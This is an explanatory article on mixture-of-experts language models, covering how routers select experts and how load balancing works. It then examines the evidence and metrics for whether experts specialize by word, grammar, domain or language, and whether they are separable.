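# Expert specialization in mixture-of-experts language models and what it reveals about modularity

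## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what would modularity mean in one?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which each input passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, selects the experts for each input. Developers use this design in large language models because it lets a model have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses to process any one word.

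The name "mixture of experts" suggests that a model has one expert for law, another for biology, and others for French or program code. If that were right, engineers could inspect, use or delete the experts one at a time. Researchers who have looked inside real models disagree about how accurate this description is. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because the word "modularity" covers several claims that need different tests.

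### An ordinary transformer layer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers that depends on the token and its context. The layer changes this vector in two steps. Attention moves information between tokens, so the hidden state for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and one about loans. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's hidden state separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and contributes to the output in proportion to the result.

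Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the hidden state. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

Deng (2026) explains in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that a token's vector already includes context by the time it reaches the feed-forward layer. A router that receives only that vector can therefore still respond to the surrounding text, and the same word can take different routes in different sentences.

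### The router, step by step

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with n feed-forward networks that have the same shape but different weights. For a token with hidden state x, the calculation has four steps:

1. The router computes a score for each expert, sᵢ = wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is a vector of learned weights belonging to expert i.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
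3. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The other experts do no computation for this token.
4. The output is a weighted sum, y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k selected experts. Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, a token might have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.11 and 0.37, which add up to 11.58. Dividing each by the total gives 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The router keeps only experts 1 and 2.

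Models differ in how they weight the selected experts' outputs. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to only the two highest scores, which is equivalent to rescaling 0.64 and 0.23 to sum to one and gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) skips the rescaling and multiplies the experts' outputs by 0.64 and 0.23.

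Suppose expert 1 returns the vector (3, −1) and expert 2 returns (1, 5). With the rescaled weights, the layer's output is 0.73 × (3, −1) + 0.27 × (1, 5), or about (2.46, 0.62), and the layer adds this to the residual stream. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The next token goes through the same procedure with its own scores. The next layer has its own router and experts, so expert 2 in one layer has no connection with expert 2 in another.

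Training adjusts the router together with the rest of the model, using text that nobody has labeled by subject. In the basic set-up, the only goal is to predict the next token better.

### Total and active parameters

Jiang and colleagues distinguish a model's total parameter count, which grows with the number of experts, from its active parameter count, the number used to process a single token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, since every expert has to be available in case the router selects it, while the active count determines the computation per token.

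Mixtral, from Mistral AI, has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 per token. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 smaller experts per layer and uses 8. Expert counts have since grown. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 896 routed experts, 16 of which process each token. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, all but one with experts.

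| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

A token in Mixtral thus uses more than a quarter of the model, while a token in Kimi K3 uses less than 4%. The number of possible combinations of experts has grown even faster. Muennighoff and colleagues calculate that there are 28 ways to choose 2 experts out of 8, but more than 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64. So in a model with many small experts, a subject may correspond to a recurring group of experts rather than a single one, if it corresponds to anything.

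Kimi K3 also has two shared experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, which are active for every token regardless of the router's choices. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to DeepSeekMoE, an earlier design, and the reasoning that if shared experts hold the knowledge all tokens need, the routed experts do not each have to keep a copy. The survey notes that Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts with 8 active, has no shared expert.

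Tests of shared experts have given mixed results. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and adds one shared expert, using equal compute. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They suggest that it lost flexibility, because the number of possible expert combinations fell from 35,960 to 4,495. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) later added a shared expert to the OLMoE architecture in *EMO* and listed it among their improvements.

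### Where the idea came from

The mixture-of-experts idea began as a proposal about modularity. When one network learns several subtasks, the weight changes for one subtask can interfere with the others. To reduce this interference, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using several small expert networks and a gating network, now called the router, so that an error on one case mainly changes the weights of the expert responsible for it.

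In their small test, the system had to tell apart four vowels from two sound frequencies, using recordings of 75 speakers. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and the experts divided the work by pair. The mixtures and the ordinary networks all classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but a mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the data to reach that accuracy, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network with six hidden neurons.

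In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton moved on to ten vowels and varied the gating network's input. When it received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it also received the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. In one typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children. The experts did specialize, but how they divided the work depended on which inputs the designers gave the gating network.

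In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues warned against training a system on a blend of its experts' outputs. Each expert then learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, which couples the experts tightly. They instead scored each expert on its own complete answer. Today's mixture-of-experts language models use such a blend, a weighted sum of expert outputs. Top-k routing limits the coupling within a layer to the few experts that a token uses, but standard training does not require any expert to be useful by itself.

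Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, brought the design to large-scale language modelling with a different aim, to increase capacity without a matching rise in computation. They trained models with between 4 and 4,096 experts, 4 of them active for each input, using roughly the same amount of computation for each model. The largest had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text) 24% lower than that of comparison models with the same computation.

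Developers still adopt mixture-of-experts models for their efficiency, and any division of the experts by subject is a by-product. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model matched the ordinary model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens and in about half the time.

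### Why routers need balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues describe this imbalance as self-reinforcing because experts that receive more tokens improve faster, and the router then selects them even more.

Jacobs and colleagues had already seen something similar in all their runs with 4 or 8 experts, where all but 2 or 3 experts ended up with practically no role. Nowlan and Hinton counted this as an advantage, since dropping surplus parameters helped the system generalize to new speakers. In a model designed to hold more parameters, it is a failure, because the idle experts occupy memory and contribute nothing, while the processors that hold the heavily used ones become a bottleneck.

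The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. In the form that Muennighoff and colleagues use, it is

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i over that batch. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even traffic makes every fᵢ and Pᵢ equal to 0.25, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If every token goes to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4. Since fᵢ is a count, which does not respond smoothly to small changes in the router's weights, the push towards balance comes through Pᵢ: the router lowers its probabilities for the experts that are already busy.

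Muennighoff and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 0.01 and added it to the training loss. When they trained without it, the router in the first layer initially sent all tokens to one expert, then began to use a second, while the rest stayed almost unused. The model trained with the penalty also predicted text better after only a few billion tokens. The researchers still consider the penalty a constraint worth removing, because it may keep experts from specializing by domain.

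Newer models rely less on an extra loss to balance traffic among experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that works mostly without one, with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Moonshot AI set each expert's allocation in Kimi K3 from the quantiles of the router's scores, according to its *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement.

### Three claims under one word

"The experts are modular" can mean at least three things.

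Modularity can mean that experts have routing preferences, so the router selects an expert more often for one kind of input than for others. Anyone who can record the router's choices can check this by counting, but the counts show only where tokens go. In an extreme case, the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 use a fixed hash function to assign experts according to the token's number in the vocabulary, so each expert receives only certain token types even before training begins.

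It can also mean functional specialization, a difference in what experts compute or contribute to the output. Two experts might receive quite different tokens and transform them in nearly the same way, while an expert that is equally active in legal, medical and literary text might perform one narrow operation in all of them. To establish functional specialization, researchers have to examine an expert's outputs or ablate it, which means switching it off and measuring what gets worse.

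The most demanding meaning is separability, the degree to which the parts serving one domain can work alone or be removed without harming the rest. Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to have this property, define modularity to mean that subsets of experts should be usable in isolation and should together form a strong general model.

Experts can be highly specialized without being separable by subject. If separate experts handle commas, dates, prepositions and legal terms, each has a clear function, but processing a contract still requires all four, and processing a medical report requires the first three. Wang and colleagues think standard models work roughly this way, with the tokens of a single text together activating most or all of the experts.

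Superposition can also make an expert's functional specialization hard to identify. In superposition, a set of neurons stores more features (properties of the text that a model represents, such as "this is French") than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated features. An expert contains many neurons and may hold a mix of features that doesn't match any named subject or function.

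The answer matters outside engineering. If skills in different fields run on shared machinery, training that improves a model at mathematics or programming may also improve it at law or medicine, and progress in one field would be a sign of progress to come in others. Sharing would also make a dangerous capability hard to remove alone, because deleting what a model needs to design a toxin might damage its ordinary chemistry. If skills sit in separable parts, improvements in one field may not carry over to others, and a developer could withhold or delete one part and keep the rest. Separable parts could also help commercially. Wang and colleagues point out that an application that needs only program code, for example, must still load the entire model, and that developers cannot update one capability of such a model without retraining all of it.

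Even if the experts were perfectly separable, only part of a language model would be modular. Every token passes through the same attention components and the same embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first vector), and all experts add their outputs to the same residual stream. In Kimi K3, layers can draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers instead of one "crowded running sum", as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls it, but every token shares that mechanism too.

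Based on the dimensions Jiang and colleagues list for Mixtral, the experts hold about 45 of its 47 billion parameters. But only 2 of the 8 experts in each layer are active for any single token, so the common part makes up roughly an eighth of the parameters in use. Removing an expert leaves intact anything the common part has learned about a subject. It also changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, so later routers may send the token to different experts.

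## How is specialization measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Even the evidence for the simplest claim about modularity, that experts have routing preferences, depends on how researchers count. Two analyses of OLMoE give opposite impressions. *MoEXViz* (2026), a paper on a visualization tool, compares the model's eight most-used experts for biomedical prompts with the eight most used for legal prompts and finds that six of the eight differ in the final layer. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison across nine subject areas and finds an average overlap of 0.87, where 1 means identical sets. The biomedical and legal sets score 0.14 on that scale.

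The two analyses used different texts and read the router at different points. Other studies also use different formulas, which can give conflicting results on the same data.

### The main measures

The most direct measure is the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to an expert. Muennighoff and colleagues define it as

share(i, D) = N(i, D) / N(D)

where N(D) is the number of tokens from domain D, and N(i, D) is the number of those tokens for which expert i is among the k selected. A router that chose at random would send each expert k/E of the tokens, where E is the number of experts in the layer. This chance level is 8/64, or 12.5%, for OLMoE and 2/8, or 25%, for Mixtral. Researchers can also count only the highest-scoring expert for each token, in which case OLMoE's chance level falls to 1/64, or 1.6%. A share of 20% is therefore high in one model and low in another.

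Enrichment compares an expert's use in one domain with its use overall:

enrichment(i, D) = share(i, D) / share(i, all text)

A value of 1 means no preference. The ratio corrects for experts that receive many tokens from every kind of text, but it depends on the mix of texts in the sample. If 90% of the sample is program code, no expert's enrichment for code can exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The ratio also ignores scale, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens counts the same as a rise from 10% to 40%. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, apply a similar ratio to the important neurons inside each expert. They call an expert enriched only if the ratio exceeds 1 and the excess is statistically significant.

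The expert that handles the most French tokens may handle just as many Spanish ones, so a high share of one language's tokens does not make an expert exclusive to that language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) therefore first finds the most-used experts for each language, then checks how each expert's use divides among languages. It counts an expert as exclusive only if one language dominates that use.

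Jaccard overlap compares the sets of most-used experts in two domains, S(A) and S(B):

J = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

This is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets would score about 0.07 on average with 8 of 64 experts, and about 0.18 with 2 of 8. To compare models of different shapes, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, correct the raw count of shared experts for chance:

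score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Two random selections share an average of 0.5 experts in Mixtral and 0.25 in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256. If two tokens share half of their experts, their overlap score after correcting for chance is 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1.

Cosine similarity uses the whole profile of shares instead of only the top of the ranking. If aᵢ and bᵢ are expert i's shares in domains A and B, then

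cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two domains' expert-use profiles is 1 when the profiles are identical and 0 when the domains have no experts in common. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines domain isolation as 1 minus a domain's average cosine similarity with the other domains. For medical text, it reports a domain isolation of 0.58 in Qwen3-235B and 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1.

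Cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap can disagree sharply when a router has no preferences. If every expert receives close to its chance share of tokens in both domains, the two usage profiles are nearly flat and their cosine similarity is close to 1. Small chance differences then determine which experts rank in the top k for each domain, so the Jaccard overlap between the two top-k sets may be close to its random level. A low Jaccard overlap can therefore result from either strong specialization or none.

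The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, use it to compare the mix of tokens that an expert receives, P, with the average mix for its layer, Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)), summed over the categories c. The result is 0 if the expert receives the same mix of tokens as the rest of the layer, and approaches 1 if it receives only a narrow kind of token that the other experts rarely receive.

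### A worked example

Suppose a layer has 8 experts, of which the router selects 2 per token, and that the sample contains equal amounts of text from domains A and B. The router sends each expert these shares of the tokens:

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Domain B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

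Each row adds up to 2 because every token goes to two experts. The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Reference value | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of the two most-used experts | 1 for identical sets | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the two profiles | 1 for identical profiles | 0.98 |
| Share of A's tokens sent to expert 3 | 25% for random routing | 20% |
| Enrichment of expert 3 in A | 1 for no preference | 1.6 |
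| Divergence of expert 3's tokens from the layer's average | 0 for the same mix | 0.07 |

By the first two measures, domains A and B use the same experts, but the router selects expert 3 four times as often for A as for B, and expert 4 four times as often for B as for A. Plotting shares against the chance level would also miss this difference, because expert 3 is below the 25% chance level in both domains. Expert 3's enrichment of 1.6 in domain A does show it.

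Half of the layer's tokens come from domain A, so even an expert that received only domain A tokens would have a divergence of just 0.31. This is partly why the expert that gets 80% of its tokens from domain A scores only 0.07. The maximum divergence depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is.

Experts 1 and 2 account for three quarters of all selections, so Jaccard and cosine are reasonable guides to which experts the model selects most often. Finding the experts that distinguish A from B requires enrichment or a similar comparison.

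Wang, Lu and colleagues also measure how far a single domain's profile is from even use of all experts, which they call routing specialization. In the example, it would be 0.86 bits for both A and B, mainly because both domains use experts 1 and 2 heavily. A high value shows that routing is concentrated, but every subject could still be using the same few experts.

Conversely, if A used only experts 1 to 4 and B only experts 5 to 8, overall use could be perfectly even although the domains shared no experts. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) therefore reports balance and specialization separately. It measures specialization as the mutual information between a token's domain and the expert the router chose, divided by the uncertainty about the domain. This gives the fraction of that uncertainty removed by knowing the expert, which is 1 in the four-and-four split and about 0.04 in the table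 above. In the models the paper examines, overall use is balanced even though routing depends on domain.

### Confounds and controls

Domains differ in vocabulary. Legal text uses "plaintiff" more often and program code has more brackets, so a router that responded only to individual words would still appear to route by domain. Comparing the same word in different contexts controls for this. Olson and colleagues did so with about 1,000 pairs of sentences in which a word had either the same sense or two different senses. In Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-R1, the selected experts overlapped less when the senses differed, and the gap was larger in the bigger models.

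Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text and recorded which experts processed it in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The experts used in the two texts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Vocabulary can therefore explain part of an expert's measured preference for a domain, and how much it explains may change with depth. Zhou and colleagues apply the same kind of control to individual neurons.

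Dataset labels identify subjects only roughly. Wang, Xu and colleagues put accounting, marketing and law into one domain. The mathematics multiple-choice set that Zhou and colleagues used includes science questions, and their Chinese sets differ from the others in content as well as language. The format of the text also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each kind of text and compared the lists. Two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% for open-ended text and 67% for multiple-choice questions, but samples of the same subject or language in different formats overlapped by only 35%. A study that compares law exam questions with medical conversations may therefore be measuring a difference in format, not subject. Comparing subjects within one format, and drawing each subject from several sources, would address these problems.

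Synthetic data avoids the labeling problem because the researchers know the true categories, but *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether findings from such data carry over to natural language. Herbst and colleagues instead derived the categories from the model. They grouped its vocabulary by similarity, first into 10 clusters and then into as many as 5,000, and calculated the divergence at each level. Specialization in broad topics should show up with few clusters, and specialization in narrow topics with many.

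Short prompts and single token positions may not represent whole texts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick object that earlier studies relied on benchmark questions of under 100 or 200 tokens, and find that routing on a prompt does not predict routing during the answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues normally record routing only at a question's last token, which may partly explain the high overlap they report for OLMoE. Recording every token of long texts, including text the model generates, gives a more representative sample. Wang, Lu and colleagues recorded routing during generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

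Small samples make rarely used experts look specialized. Suppose two domains are equally common and an expert with no preference receives just four tokens. The chance that all four come from the same domain is one in eight, so in a layer with 64 such experts, about eight would appear exclusive to one domain. Herbst and colleagues guard against this by comparing each expert's divergence with that of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average. Muennighoff and colleagues left out vocabulary items that appeared fewer than ten times when they listed the words each expert favors.

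*MoEXViz* compares biomedical and legal prompts using five prompts per domain, and its developers say that this does not yet establish the finding statistically. Zhou and colleagues checked for specialization on new text by identifying enriched experts on one set of documents and measuring routing on another. As a group, these experts still received a larger share of the traffic from their own domain than from the others. The difference ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points across six models.

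Finally, selection does not show that an expert changed the output, because the router may pick an expert that returns a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution by multiplying the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 contributes 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5 contributes 1.0, although the router ranked it lower.

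### What evidence each claim needs

Routing counts are enough to support a claim about routing preferences, as long as researchers compare them with chance and control for vocabulary, format and sample size. A claim about functional specialization also requires evidence about the experts' outputs.

The router in OLMoE sends one expert mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but the expert's output makes terms from role-playing games more likely to come next. With 5,000 clusters, Herbst and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.10 for the tokens the expert received and 0.42 for the tokens it promoted. With 10 clusters, the figures were only 0.03 and 0.11. Researchers who examined only incoming tokens, or only broad topics, would have classed this expert as a generalist.

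An expert can promote certain words without the model needing it. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing and activation statistics predict the effect of ablating an expert in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 token positions per test, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as overall usage, switched off the highest-ranked one, then separately the lowest-ranked one, and compared the damage to the next-token prediction. The statistic did not reliably identify the more important expert in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model they tried. Ranking experts by the router's weight for that token worked only in OLMoE's last layer.

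*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also finds that routing statistics can correspond poorly to the loss caused by removing an expert. The magnitude of an expert's output is also an unreliable substitute. Engmann and colleagues found that in both OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, ablating an expert displaced the residual stream far more in late layers than in early ones, but the predictive signal in the last layer appeared only in OLMoE.

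Engmann and colleagues averaged their statistics over general text, so they did not test whether an expert that the router selects more often for legal text also matters more there. They also removed one expert at one position, and the other experts may have compensated. In the five layers they tested from the first ten of OLMoE, they could remove seven of a token's eight active experts and the average loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, which lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by less than about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats, which lowers that probability by about 35%. Where experts are this redundant, the small effect of removing one is weak evidence about what a whole group does.

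Only intervention can test separability. To show that a set of experts holds a model's legal knowledge, researchers would have to delete the set throughout the model and find that the model gets worse at legal text but not at medicine or program code. If it gets equally worse at all three, the experts are important but not separable. Removing the same number of random experts, and of experts used equally often, would show whether the choice of experts mattered. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the experts shared by all the subject areas they studied and saw answers get much worse, but they acknowledge that they did not systematically run those comparisons. A second test would keep only the law experts, plus attention and the other shared components, and check whether the reduced model can still handle legal text.

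## Do experts divide text by word, grammar and position?

When researchers first recorded which tokens went to which experts in large language models, they mostly found experts that handled groups of words, such as numbers or possessives, and few signs of specialization by topic. Much of the best-known evidence comes from models released between 2021 and 2024, which had far fewer experts per layer than Kimi K3. Later studies confirm that the word itself strongly influences routing, but they also show that this influence changes with layer depth and that the measurements did not fully support some early conclusions.

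### Early observations, 2021 and 2022

Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, trained a model with a single layer of 128 experts halfway up the network, which sent each token to one expert. In sample passages, the token the model had just read often predicted which expert it used. One expert mostly received "his", "its" and "their", another "said", "says" and "noting", and a third "billion", "million" and "tonnes". The researchers concluded that the model chose experts mainly by fairly superficial signals. But they listed only selected experts, and noted that many others depended on longer context and were harder to display.

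In *ST-MoE*, Zoph and colleagues (2022) inspected routing by hand in a model with an encoder, which reads a text with gaps in it, and a decoder, which fills the gaps. Each had six expert layers with 32 experts per layer. In the encoder, some experts mainly received punctuation, and others received articles, verbs, proper names or numbers. The researchers selected these examples, and many other experts showed no clear pattern.

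They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder. As a check, they used entropy to measure how evenly the router spread the placeholder tokens that stand for gaps. The entropy would be 3.5 if all 32 experts received equal shares. It was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder's layers and 3.4 in every decoder layer.

In a multilingual version of the model, one expert received both "for" and the French "pour", and no expert seemed to specialize in one language. Zoph and colleagues think load balancing contributed to this. Training balanced the experts' work within small groups of two to four sequences, each in a single language, which tended to spread each language's tokens across all the experts. How experts divide text can therefore depend on how developers batch the training data.

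### Mixtral's routing analysis, January 2024

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts had specialized in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They used eight subsets of The Pile, a public collection of text:

- ArXiv research papers
- PubMed abstracts, which cover biology
- philosophy papers
- Wikipedia articles
- Project Gutenberg books
- GitHub program code
- StackExchange questions and answers
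- DM Mathematics, a synthetic set of mathematics problems

For each subset, they measured how often each expert was the router's first or second choice in the model's first, middle and last layers (0, 15 and 31).

Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by topic. ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were distributed very similarly across experts in all three layers. Only DM Mathematics differed slightly, most noticeably in the first and last layers. They attribute this to its synthetic text, which covers a narrow part of natural language, so the exception may have more to do with wording and format than with mathematics.

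They found more regularity when they colored each token in a few passages by its first-choice expert. The words "self" in Python code and "Question" in English text each often went through the same expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. They concluded that routing followed syntax more than domain, but they illustrated this with examples and did not count how many words behaved this way.

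They did count how often a token and the next one shared an expert. The ranges below cover the eight subsets.

| Layer | Same first-choice expert | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Chance | 12.5% | about 46% |

Two random first choices among 8 experts match one time in eight. Two random pairs share at least one expert with a probability of about 0.46, because the probability that the second pair avoids both experts in the first is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54.

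In the first layer, neighboring tokens share experts only slightly more often than they would by chance. In the middle layer, they have the same first-choice expert about twice as often as in the first layer, for the same text. By then, attention has mixed information from the surrounding text into each token's hidden state. This probably makes the hidden states of neighboring tokens more similar, so the router is more likely to send them to the same expert.

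These chance levels assume that all experts are used equally often, and uneven use would raise them. But if one expert were the first choice for a quarter of tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, chance repetition would rise only from 12.5% to about 14.3%, well below the rates in the middle layer.

### OpenMoE and routing by token identity

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a wider range of tests on their own open models. The main versions had 32 experts in each expert layer and used 2 of them per token, plus a feed-forward network that was always active. The plots show the third expert layer by default because the researchers saw no significant differences between layers.

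| Feature tested | Text used | Routing preferences found |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Subsets of RedPajama, a general training collection | Almost none; expert 21 slightly preferred code and expert 10 books |
| Programming language | Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python | No significant ones |
| Natural language | TED talks in 12 language versions | Fairly clear; Simplified and Traditional Chinese both favored experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both favored expert 14 |
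| Task | Conversations from MT-Bench, a chatbot test | Fairly clear, especially for mathematics |
| Place in the sequence | Tokens at different positions | Some; consecutive positions favored similar experts |
| Token identity | Individual tokens such as "ed" and "an" | Very strong; each token went mainly to a few experts |

Xue and colleagues found that a given token tends to go to the same few experts regardless of the text around it, which they named context-independent specialization. The token "ed" went mostly to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and "an" was similarly consistent whether it stood alone or began "another". Related tokens also shared experts. Expert 30 tended to receive "have", "has" and "had", and expert 31 tended to receive "can", "will" and "would".

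The researchers used this to explain the other preferences. Expert 21 often received code and mathematics, and the tokens most often sent to it included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. Different languages mostly use different tokens, which could explain the language preferences. It is less clear why Japanese and Korean, which are written mainly in different scripts, would often go to the same expert.

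Routing settled early in training. Xue and colleagues compared versions of the model saved at different points in training and found that the router's choice of experts for the tokens "ed" and "an" barely changed, even though they had cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective between versions. They infer that routing probably became fixed around the warm-up stage, the first steps of training. In their explanation, sending a token to an expert that doesn't usually handle it produces a larger error, so training pushes the router back to the expert that does.

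Experts' fixed preferences caused OpenMoE to drop tokens. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens, and once it is full, the layer drops any others meant for it. If a text contains many line breaks, for example, they can fill the expert that favors them, and later tokens sent to that expert are dropped. On ordinary training text, the model dropped few tokens, even after position 1,500. On multilingual text and on instructions to a chatbot, it dropped a large share of the later tokens, because the router had learned to balance tokens across experts on a different kind of text. Fine-tuning on conversations made no significant difference.

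Xue and colleagues suspect that dropping later tokens hurt the chat model in longer conversations. Its MT-Bench score fell from 4.69 in the first turn to 3.26 in the second, while the score of OpenLLaMA-3B, an ordinary model, fell from 4.36 to 3.62. Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE normally drop no tokens, but they also lost later tokens when the researchers limited how many tokens each expert could process.

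### Parts of speech in six models

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais tested the grammar claim more systematically in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (December 2024). They passed 5,000 English sentences through six models and recorded each token's routing path, the list of experts it used from the first layer to the last. They then trained a small classifier to predict each token's part of speech (noun, verb, punctuation and so on) from its path alone.

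They also identified, for each part of speech and layer, the k experts that handled the most tokens, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token. They measured what share of the routing went to those experts and compared it with the share expected under even routing.

| Model | Experts selected | Prediction accuracy, all selected experts | Prediction accuracy, top expert only | Traffic to the k favored experts | Under even routing |
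|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 52% | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 50% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 48% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 of 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 44% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 39% | 6.7% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 49% | 12.5% |

Routing paths contain information about grammar. But a baseline that assigns each word its most common part of speech scores 0.91, higher than all six models. As Antoine and colleagues point out, their classifier has a harder task because it isn't given the word. The comparison doesn't show whether the router responds to grammar or only to words. If "the" always takes the same path, the classifier can learn to label that path "article".

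The researchers' test does not settle this because they split the data token by token. Common words could appear in both the training and test sets, and two pieces of one word could end up in different sets. A stricter test would keep some words out of the training set entirely, or check whether the path for a word like "run" changes when it is used as a noun rather than a verb.

The traffic figures also don't distinguish a specialized expert from one that receives a lot of every kind of text, which would count as a favorite for every part of speech. Antoine and colleagues therefore compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole sample. The average divergence was 0.21 for DBRX, 0.23 for Mixtral, and between 0.53 and 0.73 for the other four models. So the experts receive different mixes, but Mixtral's are among the least specialized of the six.

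*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also examined routing paths and found that they group linguistically similar tokens without supervision. It reports these groups both under ordinary routing and under its own method, which makes nearby layers share router weights.

### Newer tests of word, frequency and topic

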